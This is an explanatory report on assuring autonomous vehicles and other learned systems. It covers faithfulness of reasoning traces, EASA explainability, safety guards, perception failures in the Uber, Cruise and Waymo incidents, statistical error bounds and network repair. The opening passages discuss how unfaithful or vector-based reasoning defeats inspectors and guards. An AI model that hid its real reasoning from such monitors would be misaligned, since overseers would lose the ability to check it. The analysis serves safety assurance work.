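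When a machine reasons in vectors instead of text, inspectors have no reasoning to read, developers can't grade it during training, and a guard can't compare it with the path. A second network could translate the vectors into words, but its translations would need the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation added afterwards. How much inspectors lose depends on how faithful the text was. If the text hardly affected the path, they lose a document that was misleading as well as useful.

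Developers can also use a large model that writes traces to train a smaller, faster one. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super, which has a 32-billion-parameter language model, as a teacher for models small enough to run in a car. According to the survey, a faster model may keep the driving improvement from training on traces but lose the faithfulness of the reasoning. A trace from the large model doesn't explain why the small one planned a bad path.

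### What EASA expects and what a partial explanation is worth

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes two groups of users. Developers, certifiers and investigators need detailed information about the system's inner workings to find errors, biases and limitations. Pilots and controllers need information that helps them anticipate what the system will do and decide whether to rely on it. For example, if a camera system misjudges the position of a runway, an engineer may need to know that the training data contained few wet runways at sunset, while a pilot on final approach needs to know immediately that the estimate is unreliable.

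For the first group, EASA asks developers to identify who needs explanations, what they need and how to provide them. The explanations should at least clarify how outputs depend on inputs, help to find any remaining bias and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite, because explanations are of little use without confidence in the system's performance. But it admits that even the full W-shaped process may not make a neural network transparent enough.

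Several of EASA's objectives don't require anyone to understand the network. The system should indicate how confident it is in each output and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. Engineers can check the confidence figures statistically, since about 90 per cent of the outputs given 90 per cent confidence should be right. There is no check this simple for a written reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that when developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. A guard could be one of these measures.

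This fallback is sensible because a partly faithful explanation is much better for finding faults than for showing that none remain. Suppose a network brakes for the wrong reason in 100 situations and its traces reveal 30 of them. An engineer can then fix 30 faults that ordinary tests may have missed. But an assurer who concludes from the corrected traces that the network now always brakes for the right reasons will be wrong about the other 70. An alarming trace, or one that contradicts the path, should therefore prompt an investigation, while a sensible trace should add little confidence by itself.

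Engineers can also treat a trace as a hypothesis. If it gives a stopped truck as the reason for changing lanes, they can remove the truck in simulation and see whether the car still does. The result is valid evidence about the car's behaviour whether or not the trace reflected its actual reasoning. If they repeat the test in thousands of scenes, they can state in the assurance case how often the given reason affected what the car did. A pilot or safety driver has no time for such tests and may trust a fluent explanation too much, so a warning that the system is outside its limits is probably more useful to them.

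An assurer can give more weight to a modular car's world model if it is the planner's only source of information about the car's surroundings, because the assurer can then check the planner's decision against exactly the information the planner used. This check doesn't show that the information was correct, because the world model comes from a perception network that nobody can fully explain.

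## Whether safeguards hold when perception itself is learned

Guards and proofs work best when the machine has accurate information about its surroundings. A drone's guard gets the drone's position from conventional navigation, and the collision-avoidance proofs assume that the network receives the true positions of both aircraft. A car or robot among people must locate them, largely with trained networks that interpret images and laser scans. If those networks miss a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the world model. A guard that uses the same world model then approves a path through the pedestrian, however carefully engineers verified the guard's code.

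Several groups that develop autonomous vehicles propose writing requirements for perception, identifying its hazards and collecting training data that covers those hazards, so that the perception system itself can be trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but conclude that it does not yet justify relying on the world model, so they still prefer guards that do not need learned perception.

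### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call a machine "assuredly guarded" if engineers have verified its guard by conventional methods and the guard uses no learning, either to perceive or to act. A factory robot in a "virtual cage" is an example. Ordinary software calculates the arm's position from its joint angles and stops the arm at the edge of a fixed zone. Anyone outside the zone is safe from the arm, whatever commands a network outputs.

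A guard's protection is not assured if the guard itself depends on learning, usually for perception. For example, a self-driving car's guard may check each planned path against a list of road users that a neural network has produced. One such guard, REDriver, monitors planned paths against Chinese traffic laws. A guard like this could correctly apply the rule about giving way at a crossing and still let the car drive on because the network had left a pedestrian on the crossing off the list.

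The same machine can belong to both classes, depending on the hazard. A conventional speed limiter can hold a delivery robot to walking pace without any perception, but the robot's safeguard against hitting a child may depend on a neural network.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

To verify perception in the classical way, engineers would have to specify what the world model should contain, how accurate it must be and which errors could cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers of learned perception typically have none of these specifications.

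Defining a pedestrian in words is easier than connecting that definition to pixels. Engineers could simply decide whether the term includes someone in a wheelchair, on a skateboard or pushing a bicycle. But the same person may fill 200 pixels or 200,000, may wear black at night, or may be hidden behind a parked van except for their shoes. A life-size poster of a person also produces much the same pixels as a real one.

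Engineers can still write a requirement about the world, such as "report every person within 50 metres", but they can check it only against labelled examples. Zheng and colleagues say that in open environments the link between what sensors measure and the concepts in a world model is often incomplete, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty. Proofs of robustness don't help much here, because an answer can be proven stable and still be wrong.

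A guard may not need a full specification. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it could ignore what objects are and surround each one with a conservative "safety box". However, a person standing a metre from the kerb can step into the road within a second, and a box large enough to allow for this would make the car drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement. With a smaller box, the software needs some way to predict who will step out, and developers usually base that prediction on the type of object detected.

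### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The woman was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, took over from there:

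| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
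| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. As a result, the software never detected that the woman was walking across the road.

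The system missed an easy calculation. The pedestrian entered the left lane about 3.9 seconds before impact. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second she would cross it in about three seconds and step in front of the car.

Engineers had chosen the rule about discarding positions and made other choices that mattered as much. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the NTSB considered the risk foreseeable.

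Further rules kept the car from braking hard once the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software waited one second to confirm the danger or let the human operator take over. After that, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or exceeding a limit on how quickly the braking could build up. It could not avoid the collision within those limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

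By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph if it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared as soon as the emergency arose. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at about 35 mph.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. When the company simulated the crash with the new version, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers already knew this case.

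Both sides can cite the Uber crash as evidence. The perception system never recognised a person with a bicycle at night, and engineers could not have predicted the sequence of labels it produced from any specification. But its sensors had detected something for more than five seconds, and the unstable label led to a collision because of rules that anyone at Uber could have read. More reliable classification would have helped, and so would a planner that did not depend on reliable classification.

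### A separate collision detector

The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

Volvo simulated what its automatic brake would have done, with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The car would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the brake, so a physical test is a useful check. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

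These results strongly support having a separate system. They support an assured guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense less strongly, because Volvo's braking system combined radar with a camera and had to classify what it detected. If it used a trained network to classify objects, it was independent of Uber's perception system but still relied on learned perception.

An assured detector would have to work from simple measurements, for example by triggering the brakes for any solid object in the car's path. That makes needless braking more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a driving system that correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. Uber delayed braking to avoid similar false alarms.

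A collision detector also does not address harm that involves no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

### Two perception systems instead of one

Developers can also give a machine two perception systems with different networks and training data, and preferably different sensors, so that one detects what the other misses. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. In Tempe, the woman became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after radar had detected her.

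It is much harder to determine how much a second system adds. Suppose each system misses an obstacle once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it ought to detect one. If the failures are independent, both miss it with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million demands. But suppose that a tenth of each system's failures are shared, meaning that the other fails at the same time. The probability is then

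0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

or once in 100,000. The second system now makes the car ten times safer instead of 10,000 times safer.

Failures can overlap this much even if the systems have nothing in common. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves a very hard scene, perhaps because of glare, and each system misses the obstacle in a tenth of these scenes and never otherwise. Each system then fails once in 10,000 demands. Within the hard scenes the failures are independent, so both systems fail in a hundredth of them, which is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of all demands, the same result as before.

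Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence and no strong reason to believe in it. They doubt that any training set would have included the accident in which another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi. Such difficult cases also don't seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

The car needs a rule for when its two systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either reports an obstacle, it gets the full reduction in missed obstacles but also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms become rare, but it misses an obstacle about twice in 10,000 demands, more often than with one system alone.

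Developers can instead combine the systems' outputs into a single world model. Uber did this, but its rules favoured certain sensors and the most recent detections, and the model kept changing. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design that uses the world model to predict what the sensors should measure next and corrects the model when the measurements differ. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the software can consider whether an undetected vehicle is hiding it. This design still fails if the error is consistent. If a system cannot detect white trucks against clouds, it neither predicts a truck nor receives a report of one, so it finds nothing to correct.

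For these reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby give diversity only the role that the middle layer has in a nuclear plant, which is to reduce how often the assured backup is called on.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Perception software could also raise an alarm when an input is unlike its training data. Engineers usually score how unusual each input is, for instance by measuring the distance between the network's activations and those for familiar images, and choose a score above which the alarm goes off. A low threshold causes many false alarms. If one ordinary image in 1,000 scores above it and the camera takes ten images a second, there is a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

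Flagging an object as unknown helps only if the planner treats the flag as a reason for caution. Uber's software labeled the woman "other", its category for unknown objects, 5.2 seconds before impact. The planner treated unknown objects as stationary, so the label made matters worse.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how object detection can suffer when conditions change and the software does not adapt. They used YOLOv8x, a ready-made object detector, without retraining it. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the software discards those below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the detector would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on average. When they chose it using images from clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Thresholds chosen for night brought the misses back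 within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

The researchers also tested images of fog, rain, snow and sand. Using one threshold for all conditions missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition met the limit every time, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But this requires the car to identify the condition it is in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to distinguish fog from the other conditions.

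To make the compromise explicit, Taylor and colleagues propose that designers state how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. If a detection has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs p misses, each as bad as λ false alarms. The software should therefore keep the detection if

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 99, the system keeps any detection with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real. Setting λ lets designers choose whether to accept more missed objects or more false detections, but a detector that performs poorly at night will still make many errors of one kind or the other.

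A detector trained for driving should do better than YOLOv8x, which was trained on general photographs, and a car can combine many images with data from other sensors. But developers know about night and fog in advance, and recognising a kind of object that nobody anticipated is harder.

### Statistical bounds on perception errors

Instead of trying to recognise trouble as it happens, engineers can measure how wrong perception usually is and design the rest of the machine to tolerate errors of that size. A method called conformal prediction provides the figure. Engineers collect n calibration examples that they did not use in training, record the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To allow a fraction α of larger errors, they take as their bound the error in position

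k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no more than 1.2 metres, provided the new example comes from the same mixture of situations as the others. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so opacity doesn't weaken it.

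In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined such bounds with a closed-loop proof for a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. A network estimates the car's distance from its intended line, and a filter smooths the estimates. The team generated 4,000 five-second runs. Because perception was worst near the corner, they used 1,000 runs to divide the track into nine regions and another 1,000 to calculate an error bound for each. They then proved that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls as long as the errors stay within these bounds.

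The designers had aimed for the errors to stay within the bounds throughout 95 per cent of runs, and in the 2,000 runs set aside for testing the figure was 97.5 per cent. The proof took 212.5 hours of computing. This is an advance on assuming that perception is accurate, because the designers measured the figure the proof depends on. But 95 per cent for five seconds is a modest guarantee. If successive runs were independent, the chance of staying within the bounds for a minute would be 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. Once an error exceeds a bound, the proof no longer applies, although a crash does not necessarily follow.

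The guarantee is an average, like an error rate on test images, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold in every subgroup. If a tenth of driving is at night, errors could stay within the bound 99 per cent of the time by day and only 59 per cent at night, and the average would still be 95 per cent. Separate bounds for each condition avoid this, but the car then has to recognise which condition it is in, as Taylor and colleagues' thresholds also require.

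The calibration examples must also resemble what the machine meets in service. If they don't, Li and colleagues note, nobody can trust the statistical guarantee. It matters less whether the training data resemble those conditions. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues blurred the images that a network received, and the bounds still held in about 95 per cent of runs because the calibration images had the same blur.

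A change in conditions doesn't always make the bounds too small. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tests bounds on the predicted paths of road users, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Bounds calibrated on slow traffic achieved 99.8 per cent coverage on fast traffic, because fast vehicles follow straighter paths, which are easier to predict. By contrast, the detector that Taylor and colleagues moved from day to night faced harder conditions.

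The most serious safety gap concerns objects that the network never detects. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds for the edges of the boxes that a detector draws around road users. Adapting the bounds to each image's difficulty improved the boxes' overlap with the true ones by up to 19 per cent without losing coverage, even on a data set other than the one used for calibration. But a pedestrian the detector misses has no box and so no bound. Taylor and colleagues point out that methods of this kind ignore missed objects. Their own method counts misses, but they set the limit at 20 per cent.

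Stricter limits need more data because the formula gives a usable bound only if n, the number of calibration examples, is at least 1/α − 1. Engineers who want to limit excessive errors to one in 10,000 (α = 0.0001) need at least 9,999 examples, and for one in 100 million they need about 100 million.

### What would settle the dispute

Developers could estimate how much assurance redundancy can provide by measuring how often diverse systems fail together. They could collect scenes in which one perception system failed, run the other on them, and count how often it failed too. If the second system failed in 20 out of 1,000 scenes, and the scenes were representative of the first system's failures, it would share 2 per cent of those failures. If each system failed once in 10,000 demands, the two would then fail together about twice in a million.

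A developer could realistically collect that much evidence, but not the amount needed to justify multiplying the two failure rates. The figure of 10⁻⁸ assumes independence, and it is roughly right only if no more than about one failure in 10,000 is shared. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 failures of one system with none shared, which would take 300 million demands to produce.

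The measurement also has to come from outside the car, because if both systems miss a pedestrian and the car doesn't hit anyone, its log shows no pedestrian. People have to label the scenes independently, or testers have to stage them with dummies in known positions.

The alternative is to change the machine's job so that simple sensing is enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for a shuttle bus on its own track. Lower speeds also help. Excluding any delay, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, but 9 metres from 25 mph. Uber limited its test cars to 25 mph after the crash and reported that at that speed it could remove the one-second delay before braking without causing more false alarms. Operators who want to drive at 45 mph on streets open to pedestrians still have to rely on learned perception, and their claims for it can be no stronger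 than its measured failures justify.

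## Whether failures can be diagnosed and repaired without seeing inside

When one car in a fleet fails, the operator has to find the cause and fix it, often while other cars with the same fault keep driving. With ordinary software, engineers reproduce the failure, locate the fault, fix it and show that the fix has not broken anything else.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h has the emergency brake with the hand-written rule, and it starts braking fully 196 metres behind a parked lorry. The rule should trigger it at about 20 metres. Engineers feed the recorded speed and distance into the program, and it brakes again. They work through the calculation and find that the program treated 50 km/h as 50 metres per second, which gives 2,500/14 + 15 + 2 ≈ 196 metres. They add the missing conversion, repeat all the old tests and write a new one. Because they know the cause, they can also check other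 functions that read the same speed signal and may contain the same mistake.

### When the fault lies in the weights

Suppose a learned detector misses a woman pushing a pram at dusk. Engineers can usually reproduce the miss, because the network's weights are fixed. Finding the cause is much harder, because there may be no faulty line of code. The training set may contain too few prams, or its labellers may have marked prams as luggage. The loss function may penalise misses too lightly. The code that prepares the images may darken them too much. Several of these may be true at once. Adding photographs of prams might improve the detector even if the labels were the real problem, so a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

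Correcting a network can also change what it does elsewhere. Take a very simple model that stops the car when a score s = w·x exceeds a threshold, where each number in x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is not. A stopped school bus has three features: it has flashing red lights, it is large and it is stationary. If its score is 0.25 too low, training can raise it by changing the weights to

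w′ = w + ηx

With η = 0.1, the score for the bus rises by 0.3 and the car stops. But the score for any other scene z also rises by η(x·z). A parked lorry shares two features with the bus, so its score rises by 0.2. If that score was only 0.15 below the threshold, the car will now stop behind parked lorries and wait for them to leave. Engineers can prevent this by including parked lorries in the retraining, but only if they think to. In a large network the features are learned too, so nobody has a list of the scenes that share them.

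### How investigators explained the Cruise accident

Investigators can learn a lot about a failure without examining the model's weights. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

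Exponent reconstructed the accident second by second. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the software had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the collision. The software then classified the impact as a side collision, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

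Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this, so the car moved forward at 7.7 mph to reach the kerb. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

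Each of these findings comes from comparing what happened with an intermediate output, such as the type of collision or the car's position. They also suggest repairs that don't require anyone to understand the perception network. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman points out that the car would not have dragged the woman if, after hitting her, it had waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. Requiring cars to wait after hitting a pedestrian would help regardless of why the network failed to classify her legs.

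Koopman also examines what happened before the dragging. The software had several possible ways to avoid the first impact, but it could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. An engineer who investigated only why the car moved again would leave this weakness unrepaired.

The inquiry also had limits. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff had seen. That gap concerned what people saw, and an operator can record its staff's screens much more easily than it can interpret a neural network.

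### Waymo and the school buses

Unlike the Cruise inquiry, which tested only a diagnosis, Waymo's trouble with school buses also tests a repair. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It thought similar earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

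Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software includes features that stop a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo, these features caused the problem only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus and moved the car on to clear the way.

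Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October, within weeks of the first known incident. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 cars. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

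Engineers hope for this kind of diagnosis, which identifies an old feature, a change in another component and how the two interacted. Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a neural network. No published finding attributes the failures to opacity, and two hand-written components could interact in the same way.

But the violations continued. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Five came after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five don't prove that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are harder to attribute to unfinished installation. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district lent Waymo seven buses and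 a car park in early December for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

The district had estimated the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. The five additional violations came in about eight weeks, roughly three of which were holidays, so there was about one violation per school week. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations over about five school weeks, and there would be five or fewer by chance about one time in four. These figures are therefore compatible with a modest improvement or with none.

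### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus coming the other way on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

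A bystander would have seen a car stop for a bus and then drive past it, as the recall describes. But correcting the priority given to other vehicles would not have corrected the remote worker's answer. The software may also have been at fault, either for needing to ask or for accepting the answer. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's position that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff. Senator Markey's office surveyed seven operators, all of which claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks this incident casts doubt on that claim. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

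On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ26006, into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that the agency will try to determine their causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

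Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether the correction worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the new inquiry began almost a year after that. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 8 incidents in those nine weeks and 12 in the next 39 school weeks. Then 60 per cent of incidents came after the correction, but the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo's count of citations is also weak evidence, because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

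In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit the videos, because in many of them the car neither stops nor visibly slows down. The Austin district's transport director also said that some cars did not stop at all. If so, the recall report explains only some of the incidents. Koopman speculates that Waymo may have introduced the problem by moving to end-to-end learning, but nobody has confirmed this.

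### Secrecy is a different problem

People outside a company often can't tell whether its engineers know the cause of a failure and are keeping it private, or don't know it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver assistance system was engaged each time. It claimed the crash description, the software version and whether the car was inside the system's intended operating area as confidential business information, and blacked them out in the public versions.

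The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have stopped the cars deliberately because the drivers did not respond to warnings. The two would need very different repairs, and the redacted description might be enough to show which one happened. The redactions don't indicate whether Tesla's engineers can explain what their network did. Popa also reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved Tesla's FSD Supervised system in April 2026, kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

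Disclosure would end the secrecy, but if the network itself caused the stops, engineers would still need other tools to find out why.

### What the recordings have to contain

Conventional event data recorders store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings when a crash triggers them, so they would have stored nothing about the school buses. Automated driving needs more than this, and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to establish whether a person or the software was driving, but they don't show what the software detected.

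Investigators therefore depend on the developer's own logs, as the NTSB did when it reconstructed the Uber crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, shows how much a regulator may ask for. For every incident without a crash, the agency asked for video from 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it ended, synchronised with the car's planned paths, the predicted paths of other road users, and their speeds. It also asked for recordings of any remote assistance and a brief explanation of each decision. Where the video did not make the driving fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced the decision.

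A modular car logs most of this automatically. The developer of an end-to-end model might have to add an output that predicts what the bus will do, and this output, like a reasoning trace, could be unfaithful.

### Replay and counterfactual tests

With good logs, engineers can try to reproduce a failure by feeding the recorded sensor data to the same software on an office computer. If the error doesn't recur, the log is missing something that mattered, such as a delay between two components or an answer from a remote worker.

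A recording is less useful for testing the correction. Once the new software stops for the bus, the car is no longer where it was in the recording, so the remaining camera images don't match its position. Engineers then need a simulator to model what the car's sensors would have detected and how the drivers behind it would have reacted.

Engineers can find causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a vehicle running a faulty software release drives past the bus in 20 of 200 recorded encounters. (These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published such a test.) With the old prediction method restored, it passes the bus in only 4. With the new prediction method but without the feature that avoids blocking other vehicles, it passes the bus in the same 4. The other 16 failures therefore require both the new method and the feature, and these 4 have some other cause. If the engineers correct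 the interaction and retest only the 16 encounters it explains, they will miss the 4 failures that remain.

This procedure gives a causal account without anyone inspecting the model's weights. It also works for an end-to-end model, although engineers can't swap out the prediction method because it isn't a separate part. They can instead edit the images, for example by removing the flashing lights or changing the colour of the bus, and see which edits change the path. The results depend on the quality of the edited images and cover only the edits someone thought to try.

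Engineers also need enough encounters to show that a repair works. If each of the two cars in the Austin test met a bus every two minutes, four hours would give 240 encounters. Software that drove past one bus in 1,000 would complete that test without a violation about 79 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. These should take place on streets, where buses stop on hills, around corners and behind other traffic.

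NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate violations per encounter. Without it, comparisons with human drivers are rough. Koopman divides 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, against about 1 per cent for Austin's human drivers. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so it encounters far more buses.

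### Retraining and editing the weights

Engineers usually repair a network by adding examples similar to its known failures to the training data and training it further. Researchers have also tried changing only the weights that matter most for the failure. Jeongju Sohn, Sungmin Kang and Shin Yoo tested one such method in *Arachne* (2023). Their software calculates how strongly changing each weight affects the error on the failed inputs, and how much each weight contributes to the output. It selects the weights that rank highly on these measures, then searches for new values that correct the failures while preserving answers that were already right.

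On average, the repairs also corrected 61.3 per cent of failures of the same kind that the software had not used in the repair, compared with 10.2 per cent for an earlier method. The networks' overall accuracy did not fall significantly. This is a good result for a method that needs no explanation of the failure, but nearly four in ten of the unseen failures remained. A small change in overall accuracy can also hide a serious side effect. If accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points on 100,000 images, the network makes 100 more errors, which could all involve people in wheelchairs.

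The method localises a fault by selecting weights because changing them is likely to help. Unlike finding a faulty line of code, this doesn't show that training went wrong in those weights. Changing a different set might work equally well and have different side effects.

Other methods guarantee the correction for a stated list of inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur (2021) calculate a small change to one layer that makes the network give the required answer for every input on the list, if such a change exists. The guarantee doesn't cover other inputs, so they separately measure how much accuracy the network loses on those. For a network with a few numerical inputs, the list can include whole regions of possible inputs, and engineers can check the repaired network with a verification tool. The list for a camera network is a set of photographs,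 so the guarantee doesn't cover the new images the network will receive in use.

### How much explanation a repair needs

The practical case for judging a repair by behaviour alone is strong. Parents in Austin want the cars to stop for school buses, and if the cars do so in tens of thousands of varied encounters, it matters little whether anyone can explain the weights. Operators can also add a rule that overrides the network, such as never moving while a detected stop arm is out. Such a rule corrects every failure in which the software detects the arm but the planner would still move the car, whatever the cause. The Cruise accident supports this view, since waiting for confirmation would have prevented the dragging even if the perception error remained.

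The objection is that engineers who don't know what caused a failure don't know which situations to test. If the network described earlier, which told bears from dogs by the snow, mistook a bear on grass for a dog, its engineers might collect more photographs of bears from the same snowy mountains, retrain it and get a higher test score. The network would still rely on snow, perhaps more than before. An engineer who knew this would collect photographs of bears on grass and dogs in snow, and would also doubt the network's results for every other animal photographed in only one setting.

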